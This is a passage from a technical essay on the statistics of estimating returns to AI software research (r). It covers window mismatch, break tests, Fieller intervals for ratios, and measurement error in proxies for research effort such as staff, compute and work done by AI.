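Taking the two growth rates from different periods causes further errors. Tadepalli acknowledges this mismatch in the paper's ratio. The paper's staff figures mostly start in late 2022, while its main estimate of efficiency covers April 2024 to November 2025. The other efficiency estimates in its average cover roughly a decade from 2012. The r of 1.2 implied by the original estimate from Ho and colleagues has the same problem, because their data end in 2023 and overlap with the staff figures by only about a year.

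The table below uses the same illustrative history of research input, now with a true r of one. Both series grow by 0.20 a year until hiring accelerates. In the third column, efficiency growth jumps to 0.86 as soon as input growth does. In the fourth, efficiency growth follows the Jones law of motion with λ and β both equal to one, so it catches up gradually.

| Efficiency window | Input window | Measured r, immediate response | Measured r, gradual response |
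|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 years | Last 3 years | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Full decade | Full decade | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Last 3 years | Full decade | 2.16 | 1.13 |
| Full decade | Last 3 years | 0.46 | 0.32 |

If efficiency responds immediately to inputs, dividing recent efficiency growth by long-run input growth gives an r that is far too high, and dividing long-run efficiency growth by recent input growth gives one that is far too low. Using the same period for both removes the error. If the response is gradual, an error remains even when the periods match. Over the last three years, staff numbers have grown quickly and efficiency has not caught up, so the ratio measured over those years is about half the true value. In this case, dividing recent efficiency growth by decade-long input growth comes closest to the true value, but only because two errors nearly cancel.

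Forethought's definition, which uses cumulative research, would give an estimate of exactly one in the gradual case over either matched window. But that relies on λ being one and on knowing how much research people had done before the window began. For laboratories that have grown very quickly, an analyst may have to guess that starting total, and a low guess makes cumulative research appear to grow faster than it did.

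### Telling a change of trend from a window effect

An analyst who finds faster growth in recent years can test whether this result depends on the dates by calculating the slope over a rolling window, such as years 1 to 5, then 2 to 6, and so on. Ten annual observations give six five-year windows, but neighbouring windows share four of their five observations, so random errors can make the estimates drift smoothly upwards even when true growth is constant. Only the first and last windows have no observations in common. If each annual value of A is typically wrong by a factor of two, the difference between the slopes of these two windows has a standard error of 0.31 log points a year.

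Another check is to drop the first or last observation and refit the line. With errors of the same size, dropping one end of a ten-year series typically moves the slope by about 0.05 a year, so a change of 0.15 would suggest that the trend relies heavily on one unusual model. This check won't catch an error that several recent observations share, such as one caused by switching to different tests.

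A break test compares a single straight line with a line that changes slope at some date. The usual 5% significance threshold assumes that the analyst picked the date before looking at the data, but in practice people look at the chart first. For example, in a discussion titled *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one commenter argued that the break could reasonably go anywhere up to about mid-2024, depending on which development in AI training seemed to explain it.

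If an analyst tests six possible dates for a change in slope, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 26% if the tests were independent. It is somewhat lower because the tests overlap. A simple, cautious correction is to divide the 5% by six. With ten observations, the change in slope then has to be about 3.6 times its standard error, instead of 2.4. A more exact method is to simulate many series with no break, run the same search on each, and count how often it finds a change as large as the one in the actual data.

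Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares a straight line with several alternatives, including separate trends for reasoning models, smooth curves, and a line with one break. This guards against treating a break as the only alternative to steady growth. Software chooses whether and where to put the break using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. With only ten observations, though, the penalty would be rather weak. The criterion would accept a break that reduced the squared errors by 37%. A reduction that large has about an 8% chance of happening by luck at a single date chosen in advance, and a higher chance when the software searches for the best date.

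#### What ten annual observations can detect

Suppose efficiency growth doubles halfway through a ten-year record, from 0.5 to 1.0 log points a year, and the annual values are again typically wrong by a factor of two. The standard error of the change in slope is 0.31. A test at the correct, pre-chosen date would detect the change about 29% of the time. Correcting for a search over six dates lowers that to about 9%. For an 80% chance of detection, growth would have to rise by about 1.0 log points a year if the date were known, and by about 1.4 after a search.

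Recent changes are even harder to detect. If the break comes two years before the end of the record instead of near the middle, the standard error is about 50% larger. Failing to find a break in a series this short is very weak evidence that the trend has not changed, though more years of data would help.

More frequent measurements can help if their errors are reasonably independent, but the estimate still depends on the analyst's choices. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Like the time horizons, this index reflects compute as well as software. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from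 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and is 1.4 when models from all developers are included.

An earlier calculation by Anthropic gave nearly the same answer. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that putting the break at Opus 4.5 makes the trend rise from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. The data ended with Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the previous trend line. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd pointed out that one such model might be a fluke, or might reflect Anthropic catching up with competitors or an unusually large increase in training compute. None of these explanations would imply faster growth afterwards.

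Later models make it less likely that a single jump explains all of the apparent acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off step at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Adding them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with different subsets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits well. The evidence for some acceleration therefore looks fairly good, but the estimated size of the acceleration still depends on how the analyst treats Mythos and on which later models the data include.

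## Why a ratio of two uncertain numbers needs its own interval

After an analyst has chosen the dates, the growth-rate ratio is still one uncertain number divided by another. Its interval can be lopsided or have no upper limit even when both growth rates have ordinary standard errors.

Suppose efficiency grows at 0.99 log points a year with a standard error of 0.32, and research input grows at 0.86 with a standard error of 0.13. The efficiency figures come from the original estimate by Ho and colleagues, with the standard error set at about a quarter of the width of their 95% interval. The input figures come from Tadepalli, who gives a range of 0.64 to 1.15 for staff growth. The estimate of r is then 0.99/0.86, or 1.15. For now, assume that the two errors are independent and normally distributed.

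Dividing the ends of the two 95% intervals gives a range for r that is too wide, because both errors would have to be large and in opposite directions to produce its extremes. The lowest efficiency growth divided by the highest input growth is 0.33, and the highest efficiency growth divided by the lowest input growth is about 2.7.

### Why the uncertainty is lopsided

Overestimating the denominator, input growth, distorts r more than underestimating it by the same amount. If input growth is really 0.60, two standard errors below the estimate, r is 1.65. If it is really 1.12, two standard errors above, r is 0.88. The estimate of r is therefore 0.50 too low in the first case and 0.27 too high in the second.

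Published intervals for r show this pattern. Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 has a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which extends more than twice as far above the estimate as below it. The interval is nearly symmetric in proportional terms, since each end differs from the estimate by a factor of about 2.4. Tadepalli also quotes a language-model estimate of 1.89 from Ho and Whitfill, and its range of 1.07 to 3.21 likewise extends further above the estimate than below it but is nearly symmetric in proportional terms.

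### Why the ratio has no mean or variance

The problem gets much worse if input growth could be close to zero. Suppose its standard error is 0.45 instead of 0.13, and we draw both growth rates many times from their normal distributions. About 2.8% of the draws for input growth would be negative, and some others would be just above zero. Dividing 0.99 by 0.01 gives 99, and dividing by 0.001 gives 990.

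Denominators this small are rare, but the ratio grows as fast as they become rarer. About 0.28% of draws give a ratio larger than 100 in size, positive or negative, and about 0.028% give one larger than 1,000. The ratios between 100 and 1,000 therefore add about 0.65 to the average size of the ratio. Those between 1,000 and 10,000 add about another 0.65, as does each further tenfold range, so the average size is infinite. This means the ratio has no mean and no finite variance.

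The ratio has no mean whenever its denominator is normally distributed, however precise the denominator is. Whether this matters in practice depends on how many standard errors separate the denominator from zero. With a standard error of 0.13, zero is 6.6 standard errors away and a negative draw would turn up about once in 50 billion, so nobody would notice the missing mean.

Forecasts of when an intelligence explosion would happen have the same problem. In the simplest model, the time until efficiency becomes infinite is inversely proportional to λ − β. If efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, that time is about 17 months when λ − β is 0.39 and about 14 years when it is 0.039. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a model in which improvements arrive at random times. If λ − β is positive but could be arbitrarily close to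 zero, the explosion is certain to happen, but the average wait for it is infinite.

### Medians do not divide neatly

Every distribution has a median, so analysts often report medians for λ, β and r. But the median of λ divided by the median of β is not necessarily the median of r. Suppose (λ, β) is equally likely to be (1, 2), (2, 3) or (4, 1). The medians of λ and β are both 2, so their ratio is 1, but the possible values of r are 0.5, 0.67 and 4, and their median is 0.67.

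The two calculations agree if λ and β are normally distributed and β is certain to be positive, but their distributions are often skewed. Erdil and colleagues estimated the returns to research on software for linear programming, a standard method for problems such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. Their median λ is 1.26 and their median β is 1.29. The ratio of those medians is 0.98, but their median r is 1.08, so an analyst who divided the medians would wrongly place the field below the threshold. For reinforcement learning, the ratio of the medians is 1.45 and the median ratio is 1.58.

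Averages over several fields are even harder to interpret. Chan and colleagues give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and Li and colleagues use the ratio of the two, 1.39, as an illustrative value of r. Both λ and β are averages of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three subfields of AI, so 1.39 isn't an estimate for any one subfield and isn't comparable with Ho and Whitfill's median r of 1.26 for computer vision.

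### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way to calculate an interval for a ratio without dividing by the uncertain denominator. His method tests every possible value of the ratio, r, and keeps those that are consistent with the data.

If a trial value of r is correct, then g_A = r × g_I, and the difference g_A − r × g_I should be zero apart from measurement error. Write s_A and s_I for the standard errors of the two growth rates. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

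√(s_A² + r²s_I²)

For example, an r of 2 gives a difference of 0.99 − 1.72 = −0.73, with a standard error of 0.41. That is 1.8 standard errors from zero, which could easily happen by chance, so we keep 2. An r of 2.5 gives a difference of −1.16, with a standard error of 0.46. That is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so we reject it.

The 95% interval contains every r for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero:

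(g_A − r g_I)² ≤ 1.96²(s_A² + r²s_I²)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in r gives

(g_I² − 1.96²s_I²)r² − 2g_A g_I r + (g_A² − 1.96²s_A²) ≤ 0

With the numbers in the example, this is

0.675r² − 1.703r + 0.587 ≤ 0

The left-hand side is zero at r = 0.41 and r = 2.11 and negative in between, so Fieller's interval runs from 0.41 to 2.11. It extends 0.74 below the estimate of 1.15 and 0.96 above it.

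The method's interval excludes the true r only when g_A − r g_I is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. With normal errors and known standard errors, this happens in exactly 5% of reruns, however imprecise the denominator is.

Two of the assumptions strongly affect the interval. The 1.96 is too small for short series. With five annual points behind each growth rate, the multiplier would again be about 3.18, and the same estimates and standard errors would give an interval from −0.03 to 3.03. The errors may also be correlated, in which case the squared standard error of the difference becomes s_A² + r²s_I² − 2rc, where c is the covariance of the two errors. A correlation of 0.5 would narrow the original interval to 0.48 to 1.81, and a correlation of −0.5 would widen it to 0.36 to 2.40. Tadepalli treats the errors as independent because the two growth rates come from unrelated data, which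 seems reasonable.

#### Three possible shapes

A plot with input growth on the horizontal axis and efficiency growth on the vertical axis helps explain why Fieller's interval is sometimes infinite. The estimate is the point (0.86, 0.99), and the estimated r is the slope of the line from the origin through that point. An ellipse around the point extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. Fieller's interval contains the slope of every line through the origin that touches or crosses the ellipse.

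In the original example, the whole ellipse lies to the right of the vertical axis. The lines through the origin that meet it have slopes between 0.41 and 2.11, so the interval is finite.

If the standard error of input growth rises to 0.45, the ellipse stretches just across the vertical axis. A vertical line now meets it, and a vertical line has an infinite slope. Lines tilted slightly further have very large negative slopes. The quadratic becomes

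−0.038r² − 1.703r + 0.587 ≤ 0

and the interval consists of every r above 0.34 together with every r below about −45. Only the values in between are ruled out. Since research staff have clearly grown, we can ignore the negative values, but the data still put no upper limit on r.

If both standard errors were 0.7, the ellipse would contain the origin. Every line through the origin would then meet the ellipse, so the interval for r would include every real number.

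Fieller's method gives an infinite interval whenever the data cannot rule out zero input growth, which in this example means a standard error above 0.44. This is appropriate because if input growth might be zero, r might be arbitrarily large. No method that always gives a finite interval can guarantee that it will capture the true ratio 95% of the time.

### The delta method and the bootstrap

Most analysts use something simpler. The delta method treats the ratio as if it were a straight line near the estimate. A small error in g_A changes r by that error divided by g_I, and a small error in g_I changes r by about −r times the error divided by g_I. Combining the two gives the standard error

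√(s_A² + r²s_I²)/g_I

In the example, the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of 1.15, or 0.35 to 1.96. The table compares the two methods as input growth becomes less certain.

| Standard error of input growth | Delta method | Fieller's interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 to 1.88 | 0.42 to 1.88 |
| 0.13 | 0.35 to 1.96 | 0.41 to 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 to 2.13 | 0.39 to 3.02 |
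| 0.35 | −0.02 to 2.32 | 0.37 to 5.96 |
| 0.40 | −0.13 to 2.43 | 0.35 to 13.3 |
| 0.45 | −0.24 to 2.54 | above 0.34, or below −45 |

The delta method widens the interval at both ends, but nearly all of the extra uncertainty from noise in research input is at the upper end. That noise can leave the data unable to rule out a very large r, while barely weakening the evidence against a very small one. With a standard error of 0.40, for example, the delta method gives an upper limit of 2.4, although the data are consistent with an r of 13.

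Taking logarithms first gives a better approximation, because it turns the ratio into a difference:

ln r = ln g_A − ln g_I

On a logarithmic scale, the published ranges correspond to standard errors of about 0.30 for efficiency growth and 0.15 for input growth, which combine to 0.33 for the ratio. The interval therefore extends a factor of about 1.9 either way, from 0.60 to 2.20. Its lower end is higher than Fieller's 0.41 mainly because the efficiency interval from Ho and colleagues, 0.58 to 1.85, is lopsided. Fieller's calculation treats that interval as symmetric, with a standard error of 0.32, which makes very slow efficiency growth look more likely than they found. But the logarithmic method requires both growth rates to be positive, so it doesn't work when the denominator might be zero.

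With the bootstrap, an analyst recalculates r for each resampled dataset and keeps the middle 95% of the results. If input growth is well away from zero and the errors are normal, this gives nearly the same interval as Fieller's method. But the bootstrap interval is always finite, because every recalculated r is finite. With a standard error of 0.45, it would run from about −2 to 8, including negative values of r that Fieller's method excludes and omitting values above 8 that are consistent with the data.

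The choice of method for computing the interval hardly matters when the denominator is precise. In Erdil and colleagues' maximum-likelihood fit to the Stockfish data, the denominator β is 0.476 with a standard error of 0.066, which puts it about seven standard errors above zero. Tadepalli uses the bootstrap standard error of 0.15 for the ratio r to build a symmetric interval from 0.53 to 1.12. Fieller's method gives almost the same interval, 0.54 to 1.15, using the correlation of roughly 0.5 between the errors in λ and β that the published standard errors imply.

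### Research and productivity in the United States

Erdil and colleagues also fitted the Jones law of motion to American productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. They had 66 yearly observations from 1948 to 2014, far more than anyone has for most kinds of AI software. For research input they used a series from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who divided spending on intellectual property by an estimate of researchers' wages. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%, so the growth-rate ratio is about 0.27.

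Maximum likelihood gave a similar r of 0.245, from a λ of 1.33 (standard error 0.82) and a β of 5.42 (standard error 2.51). Erdil and colleagues then ran a bootstrap with 100 repetitions, which gave r a standard error of 17.4, about 70 times the estimate.

They point out that the standard error should be infinite, since r is roughly the ratio of two normal variables and the denominator can come close to zero. Another 100 repetitions could therefore give a completely different figure from 17.4, and running more would not make it converge. A single repetition with a ratio of about 174 in size, such as a λ of −0.35 over a β of 0.002, would be enough to produce the 17.4.

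In six of the 100 repetitions λ was negative, which would mean more research slows progress. Erdil and colleagues consider this unrealistic. When they kept only the repetitions with a positive λ, the median r was 0.251 and the standard error fell to 0.056.

The apparent precision of that estimate comes from assuming that research input has a positive effect. Erdil and colleagues tested whether the data support this assumption by comparing the best fit with the best fit in which λ is zero. The p-value was 0.13, meaning that if research input had no effect, an improvement in fit at least this large would appear by chance about 13% of the time, compared with the usual threshold of 5%. In the bootstrap, λ was negative 6% of the time, and doubling this to allow for errors in both directions gives 12%, close to the test's result. On the chess data, the same test gave a p-value of 0.004.

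These 66 years of data provide only weak evidence that measured research input affects productivity at all, partly because both series rise together so steadily that λ and β are nearly impossible to tell apart. Bloom and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that λ equals one, which gave a β of about 3.1 and an r of 0.32. Someone who already has good reason to think that research drives productivity can accept an r of roughly 0.25 to 0.3, but these data would do little to convince someone who doubts it.

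The data still limit the plausible values of r, even though its standard error is infinite. The estimate of β is 2.2 standard errors above zero, just enough to make Fieller's interval finite. If the errors in λ and β had a correlation of 0.9, for example, the interval would run from −0.38 to 0.41. It would include zero, in line with the p-value, but exclude one by a wide margin.

### Testing whether r is above one

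We can test whether r is greater than one without an interval for r. If research input is growing, r = g_A/g_I is greater than one exactly when the difference g_A − g_I is greater than zero. This difference has a finite mean and variance and a symmetric interval.

In the example, the difference is 0.99 − 0.86 = 0.13 log points a year, with a standard error of √(0.32² + 0.13²), or 0.35, and a 95% interval from −0.55 to 0.81. The difference is only about 0.4 standard errors above zero, so the data are consistent with r being above or below one. An analyst with no prior view about either growth rate would put the probability that r is above one at about 65%. Tadepalli's simulations, which use slightly slower efficiency growth and wider error bars, give 56%.

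This test of the difference is the same one that Fieller's method applies at r = 1, so the two always agree about the threshold. But the difference stays easy to interpret when the interval for r becomes infinite. Suppose research input grows at 0.21 log points a year, Tadepalli's figure for research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector, and the standard errors remain 0.32 and 0.13. The ratio is 4.7, but input growth is only 1.6 standard errors above zero, so Fieller's interval has no upper limit. The difference is 0.78 with a standard error of 0.35, which puts it 2.3 standard errors above zero. An analyst could be reasonably confident that r is above one but would have almost no idea how far above.

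The shortcut fails if input growth might be negative, because dividing by a negative number reverses the inequality. This is rarely a concern for AI research, where every common measure of effort has been rising. For a regression, the equivalent test is whether λ > β, provided β is positive. In the chess data, λ − β is −0.08, with a standard error of about 0.07 given the same correlation of 0.5. This is weak evidence that r is below one.

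The difference also makes it easy to see that efficiency growth is the main source of uncertainty. Its error accounts for 86% of the variance in the main example. Knowing the growth of research input exactly would reduce the standard error of the difference only from 0.35 to 0.32. Halving the error in efficiency growth would reduce it to 0.21, but a difference of 0.13 would still be smaller than its standard error. With the original errors, efficiency would have to grow by about 1.54 log points a year, or 4.7-fold, for the data to establish at the usual 5% level that r is above one.

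## Noise in the measure of research effort

The standard error of 0.13 for research input growth comes from the range of published figures for laboratory staff. But staff numbers are only a proxy for research effort, and they can misstate it in ways this range does not cover. Random errors in individual years pull some regression estimates towards zero but hardly affect the growth-rate ratio. If staff numbers grow faster or slower than true effort, the ratio is wrong by the same proportion, however many years of data there are.

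### Attenuation

On a steady path, ln A rises by r for each log point of research input. An analyst could therefore estimate r as the slope b in

ln A = a + b ln I + e

where e stands for everything else that affects efficiency. Suppose the analyst only has a proxy, x = ln I + u, where u is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to both ln I and e.

The least-squares slope is the covariance of x and ln A divided by the variance of x. Since u has nothing to do with ln A, the covariance is still b × var(ln I), but the variance of x is now larger. In a large sample the slope tends to

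b × var(ln I)/(var(ln I) + var(u)) = κb

where κ is the reliability ratio. On a chart, the errors spread the points out horizontally without moving them up or down, which makes the best-fitting line flatter. In a linear regression, random error in the variable on the left only makes the slope less precise, as Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*.

#### Levels and changes

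Noise in the proxy matters less when the true input varies more. If ln I rises by 0.86 a year for ten years, it covers a range of 8.6 and has a variance of about 8.6²/12, or 6.2. Suppose the proxy has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it is typically wrong by about a third. The errors have a variance of 0.09, which makes κ about 0.99. If the true r is 1.3, the regression gives 1.28.

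Now suppose the analyst regresses the yearly change in ln A on the yearly change in ln I, and that efficiency responds to research within the year. The steady part of input growth no longer helps the estimate, because it is the same every year. If true input growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.2, its variance is 0.04. Each measured change contains the errors of two years, with a combined variance of 0.18. So κ is 0.04/0.22, or about 0.18, and a true r of 1.3 would be estimated as 0.24.

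Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, show that longer changes usually suffer less, because the true series has had more time to move while the noise still comes from only two measurements. If the variation in growth is independent from year to year, the results are:

| Data in the regression | True variance | Noise variance | κ | Estimate when r is 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
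| Levels over ten years | 6.2 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
| Five-year changes | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| One-year changes | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

A ten-year record contains only two five-year changes that don't overlap, however.

Persistent errors affect regressions on changes less, because subtracting one year from the next removes most of the error. If errors in neighbouring years have a correlation of 0.95, the noise variance of a one-year change falls from 0.18 to 0.009 and κ rises to 0.82. A staff count that omits the same office every year is therefore less of a problem than one based on a new guess each year.

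Attenuation does not affect the growth-rate ratio, because the ratio uses only the overall trend. Independent errors of 0.3 in the first and last years of a decade typically change the measured growth of 0.86 by about 0.04, and are as likely to raise it as to lower it.

#### The regression for λ and β

The logarithmic regression that estimates λ and β separately is more vulnerable to this noise than a regression in levels, even though it uses the level of ln I. The regression also includes ln A, which has a similar trend, so only the variation in ln I that ln A does not share helps to identify λ. In the American productivity data that Erdil and colleagues analysed, ln I and ln A had a correlation of 0.974. That correlation reduces the useful variance in the example from 6.2 to about 0.32, and κ is then 0.78.

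The estimate of λ therefore falls by 22%, but the estimate of β changes too. Because ln A rises along with research input, the regression credits it with some of the effect of research, which partly hides the diminishing returns. In a large sample the estimates tend to

estimated λ = κλ

estimated β = β − (1 − κ)λπ

where π is the slope from a regression of true ln I on ln A. On a steady path π is close to β/λ, so both estimates shrink by about the same factor and their ratio is still r.

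Away from the path, the estimate of r changes. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and a laboratory has hired so quickly that its research input has grown twice as fast as its efficiency, making π equal to 2. The estimated λ is then 0.78 and the estimated β is 0.56, so the estimated r is 1.39 instead of 1. If efficiency has instead grown twice as fast as input, the estimated r is 0.88.

### Berkson error and drift

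So far the error has been classical, which means that the measured value scatters randomly around the true one. In Berkson error, named after the statistician Joseph Berkson, the true value scatters around the recorded one. This typically happens when an analyst gives every case a standard figure. In symbols, ln I = x + u, with u unrelated to x. Substituting this into the equation for ln A gives

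ln A = a + bx + (bu + e)

With Berkson error, the slope on x is still b. The error makes the estimate less precise but doesn't pull it towards zero, so dividing by κ would introduce a bias.

Drift is a trend in the gap between the proxy and true effort. If the proxy grows d log points a year faster than true effort, the growth-rate ratio becomes g_A/(g_I + d).

All three kinds of error could affect the data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a commercial database, and any random mistakes in it would be classical error. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every laboratory and year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Variation in the true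 fraction that is unrelated to training compute would be Berkson error, and a rise or fall in the fraction over the decade would be drift.

The staff figures also include people in operations and product teams, which doesn't affect measured growth if the share of researchers is constant. But if researchers fell from 60% to 40% of staff over three years, research staff would have grown by 0.14 log points a year less than total staff. With measured input growth of 0.86 and efficiency growth of 0.92, correcting for this would raise r from 1.07 to 1.27.

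#### Work done by AI

Drift in the opposite direction has probably become important very recently, because staff counts leave out research done by AI. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, although they regard 2024 as borderline. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

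If Anthropic's staff did as much work as before and AI's work was additional, total research effort rose by 34%, or 0.29 log points, in five months without any hiring. Adding this to a year of staff growth (0.86 log points) gives input growth of 1.15 and lowers the estimate of r from 1.07 to 0.80. The true adjustment could be much smaller, since AI may be doing work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

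*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the effect of better AI on research effort as the hardest part of the feedback loop to measure. It suggests estimating this effect from research budgets. If a company spends a share S of its research budget on running AI researchers, a 1% improvement in AI capabilities raises total research effort by about γS%, where γ is the value of that improvement relative to running 1% more copies. If S is 20% and γ is 1, a 10% improvement in capabilities would raise research effort by about 2%. This method requires an estimate of γ and spending figures that companies mostly keep private.

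### How r depends on the proxy

The table divides the same efficiency growth, Tadepalli's 0.92 log points a year, by the growth of five proxies.

| Proxy for research input | Growth (log points per year) | Main omissions | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of computer vision papers that use deep learning | 0.64 | Unpublished company research, compute | 1.4 |
| OpenAI staff | 0.85 | Outside research, compute, work done by AI | 1.1 |
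| OpenAI compute spending | 1.3 | Outside research, researchers' labour | 0.7 |
| OpenAI staff and compute combined | 1.15 | Outside research | 0.8 |
| Research and engineering staff across the AI sector | 0.21 | Compute, work done by AI | 4.4 |

The figure for authors follows from Erdil and colleagues' growth-rate ratio of 1.45 for computer vision, where efficiency doubled every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The other proxies cover different years, so not all of the variation in r comes from the choice of proxy. But the three OpenAI measures all cover the period since late 2022, and they give values of r on both sides of the threshold.

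Growth in compute spending was above Tadepalli's range of 0.64 to 1.15, and growth in sector-wide staff was below it. The finding that input growth accounts for only 11% of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the assumption that laboratory staff are roughly the right measure of research effort.

#### Labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill's combined measure gives compute growth a weight of two-thirds and staff growth a weight of one-third. If companies buy inputs in competitive markets and divide their budgets efficiently, 1% more compute should raise research effort by 1% times compute's share of the budget. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, a compute share of 59%. Ho and Whitfill's more detailed calculation gave about 75%, and they used the average of the two. The exact weight makes little difference, since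 either share would put the growth of the combined input between 1.1 and 1.2.

Whether the measure includes compute matters much more. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth alone credits researchers with progress that may have depended on having more compute for experiments. Including compute avoids this, but then the result is the return to expanding labour and compute together, which Chan and colleagues point out is higher than the return to labour alone.

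Spending is also an imperfect measure of the inputs it buys. It understates growth in compute when compute gets cheaper, and overstates growth in labour when researchers' wages rise. Dividing by average wages corrects for higher pay, but Erdil and colleagues note that people who join a growing field may be less productive than those already in it, in which case the corrected figure still overstates growth in labour.

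#### Research from outside

Any proxy for research effort counts some research and leaves out the rest, but ideas from the excluded research can still contribute to progress. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", shortcuts between layers that computer vision researchers had developed. A count of papers on language would miss that work, but adding all computer vision papers would include much research that never helped language models.

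Leaving out relevant research distorts r only if that research grows at a different rate from the research that is counted. Suppose OpenAI's staff supply 60% of the effort behind its software, growing at 0.85 a year, and outside researchers supply the other 40%, growing at 0.20. Total effort then grows at 0.59, and r is 1.6 instead of 1.1. Ho and Whitfill think that leaving out outside research probably does make r too low, since academic research seems to have grown more slowly than research at the laboratories. A narrow count of a new field also tends to grow quickly because it starts from a small number.

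Erdil and colleagues found that often no available proxy for research effort predicts progress much better than leaving research out altogether, which makes it hard to choose a proxy by how well it predicts. Research may have little effect, or attenuation from noise in the proxies may be making the effect look smaller than it is.

#### A longer record

Measures of research effort can diverge even over decades. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) compares measures of American research between 1968 and 2019. The number of researchers grew by 2.1% a year, research spending divided by researchers' wages by 2.45%, and the stock of research equipment and other capital by 3.4%. Patents in force, one possible measure of accumulated ideas, grew by 2.4%. The ratio of output growth to input growth is therefore 1.15, 0.98 or 0.71, depending on the input. The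 threshold of one has no special meaning for patents, but not knowing which input is right leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of 1.6.

Including capital also changed how Growiec and colleagues explained slowing progress. They no longer found that ideas were getting harder to find, and concluded instead that researchers needed more equipment to find them.

### Noise in measured efficiency

The regression for λ and β has the growth rate of A on the left and ln A at the start of each interval on the right, so random error in A enters both sides. The error would normally be harmless if it were only on the left.

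Suppose a test overstates the efficiency of the software available in June. Measured growth over the following months will then be too low. If the test understates June's efficiency, measured growth will be too high. High measured efficiency therefore tends to come before slow measured growth even if there are no diminishing returns, and this raises the regression's estimate of β.

Write G for the typical rise in ln A between one measurement and the next, and let κ now be the reliability of ln A after removing the variation it shares with research input. If the errors are independent and small compared with G, the estimate of β tends to

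κβ + (1 − κ)/G

This error pulls the estimate of β towards 1/G, rather than towards zero as ordinary attenuation would. If β is 1, κ is 0.9 and efficiency rises by 0.4 log points between half-yearly measurements (G = 0.4), the estimate is 1.15. With quarterly measurements of the same quality, G is 0.2 and the estimate is 1.4. With yearly measurements, the estimate is about 1.03. Splitting a noisy record into shorter intervals adds observations but can make this bias worse.

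The half-yearly data give an inflated β of 1.15, which also affects the estimate of λ. When ln A and ln I rise together, the regression overestimates λ by the error in β times the slope of true ln A on ln I. On a steady path with an r of 1, that slope is about 1, so the estimate of λ also rises from its true value of 1 to 1.15 and r doesn't change. If the estimate of λ stayed at 1, r would be 0.87. If efficiency has grown only half as fast as research input, the estimate of λ rises to 1.075 and r is 0.93. If efficiency has grown twice as fast as research input, r is 1.13.

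Noise in A therefore moves the estimate of r towards the growth-rate ratio, and noise in I moves it away. For a laboratory that has hired faster than its efficiency has grown, noise in A makes the estimate of r too low and noise in I makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

More elaborate methods can have the same problem. Erdil and colleagues' maximum-likelihood model of Stockfish allows for randomness in progress but treats each measurement of efficiency as exact. If a rating is too high by chance, the later return to normal appears in the model as unusually slow progress.

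### Correcting for random error

#### A second proxy

An instrument is a variable that is related to true research input but not to the errors in the regression. A second proxy can serve as one if its mistakes are independent of the first proxy's. With x₁ and x₂ as the yearly changes in the two proxies, the estimate of r is

cov(x₂, change in ln A)/cov(x₂, x₁)

The independent errors drop out of both covariances. In the example with a true r of 1.3, the numerator is 0.052 and the denominator is 0.04, so the estimate is 1.3 instead of 0.24.

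If the two proxies share errors, the covariance in the denominator includes them and is too large. For example, if each proxy has a noise variance of 0.18 in yearly changes and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the denominator rises from 0.04 to 0.13 and the estimate falls to 0.40. Shared errors are likely in practice because counts of papers and authors often rely on the same database's topic labels, so a change in labelling affects both. With only two proxies, an analyst also cannot tell whether they move together because of shared errors or because of real changes in research effort.

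Even with independent errors, the second proxy needs to predict the first reasonably well. Hausman warns that estimates from a weak instrument can be badly biased while their standard errors look normal. In the example, each proxy explains only about 3% of the variation in the other's yearly changes. The F-statistic measures the strength of this relationship, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. Reaching 10 would require data on nearly 300 yearly changes.

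Pooling laboratories gives more observations, but Whitfill and Wu still had only 27. To estimate how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, they used local wages as an instrument for the cost of researchers relative to compute. The F-statistic was 125 in one version of their model but 9.9 in the version that allowed for the growing size of experiments.

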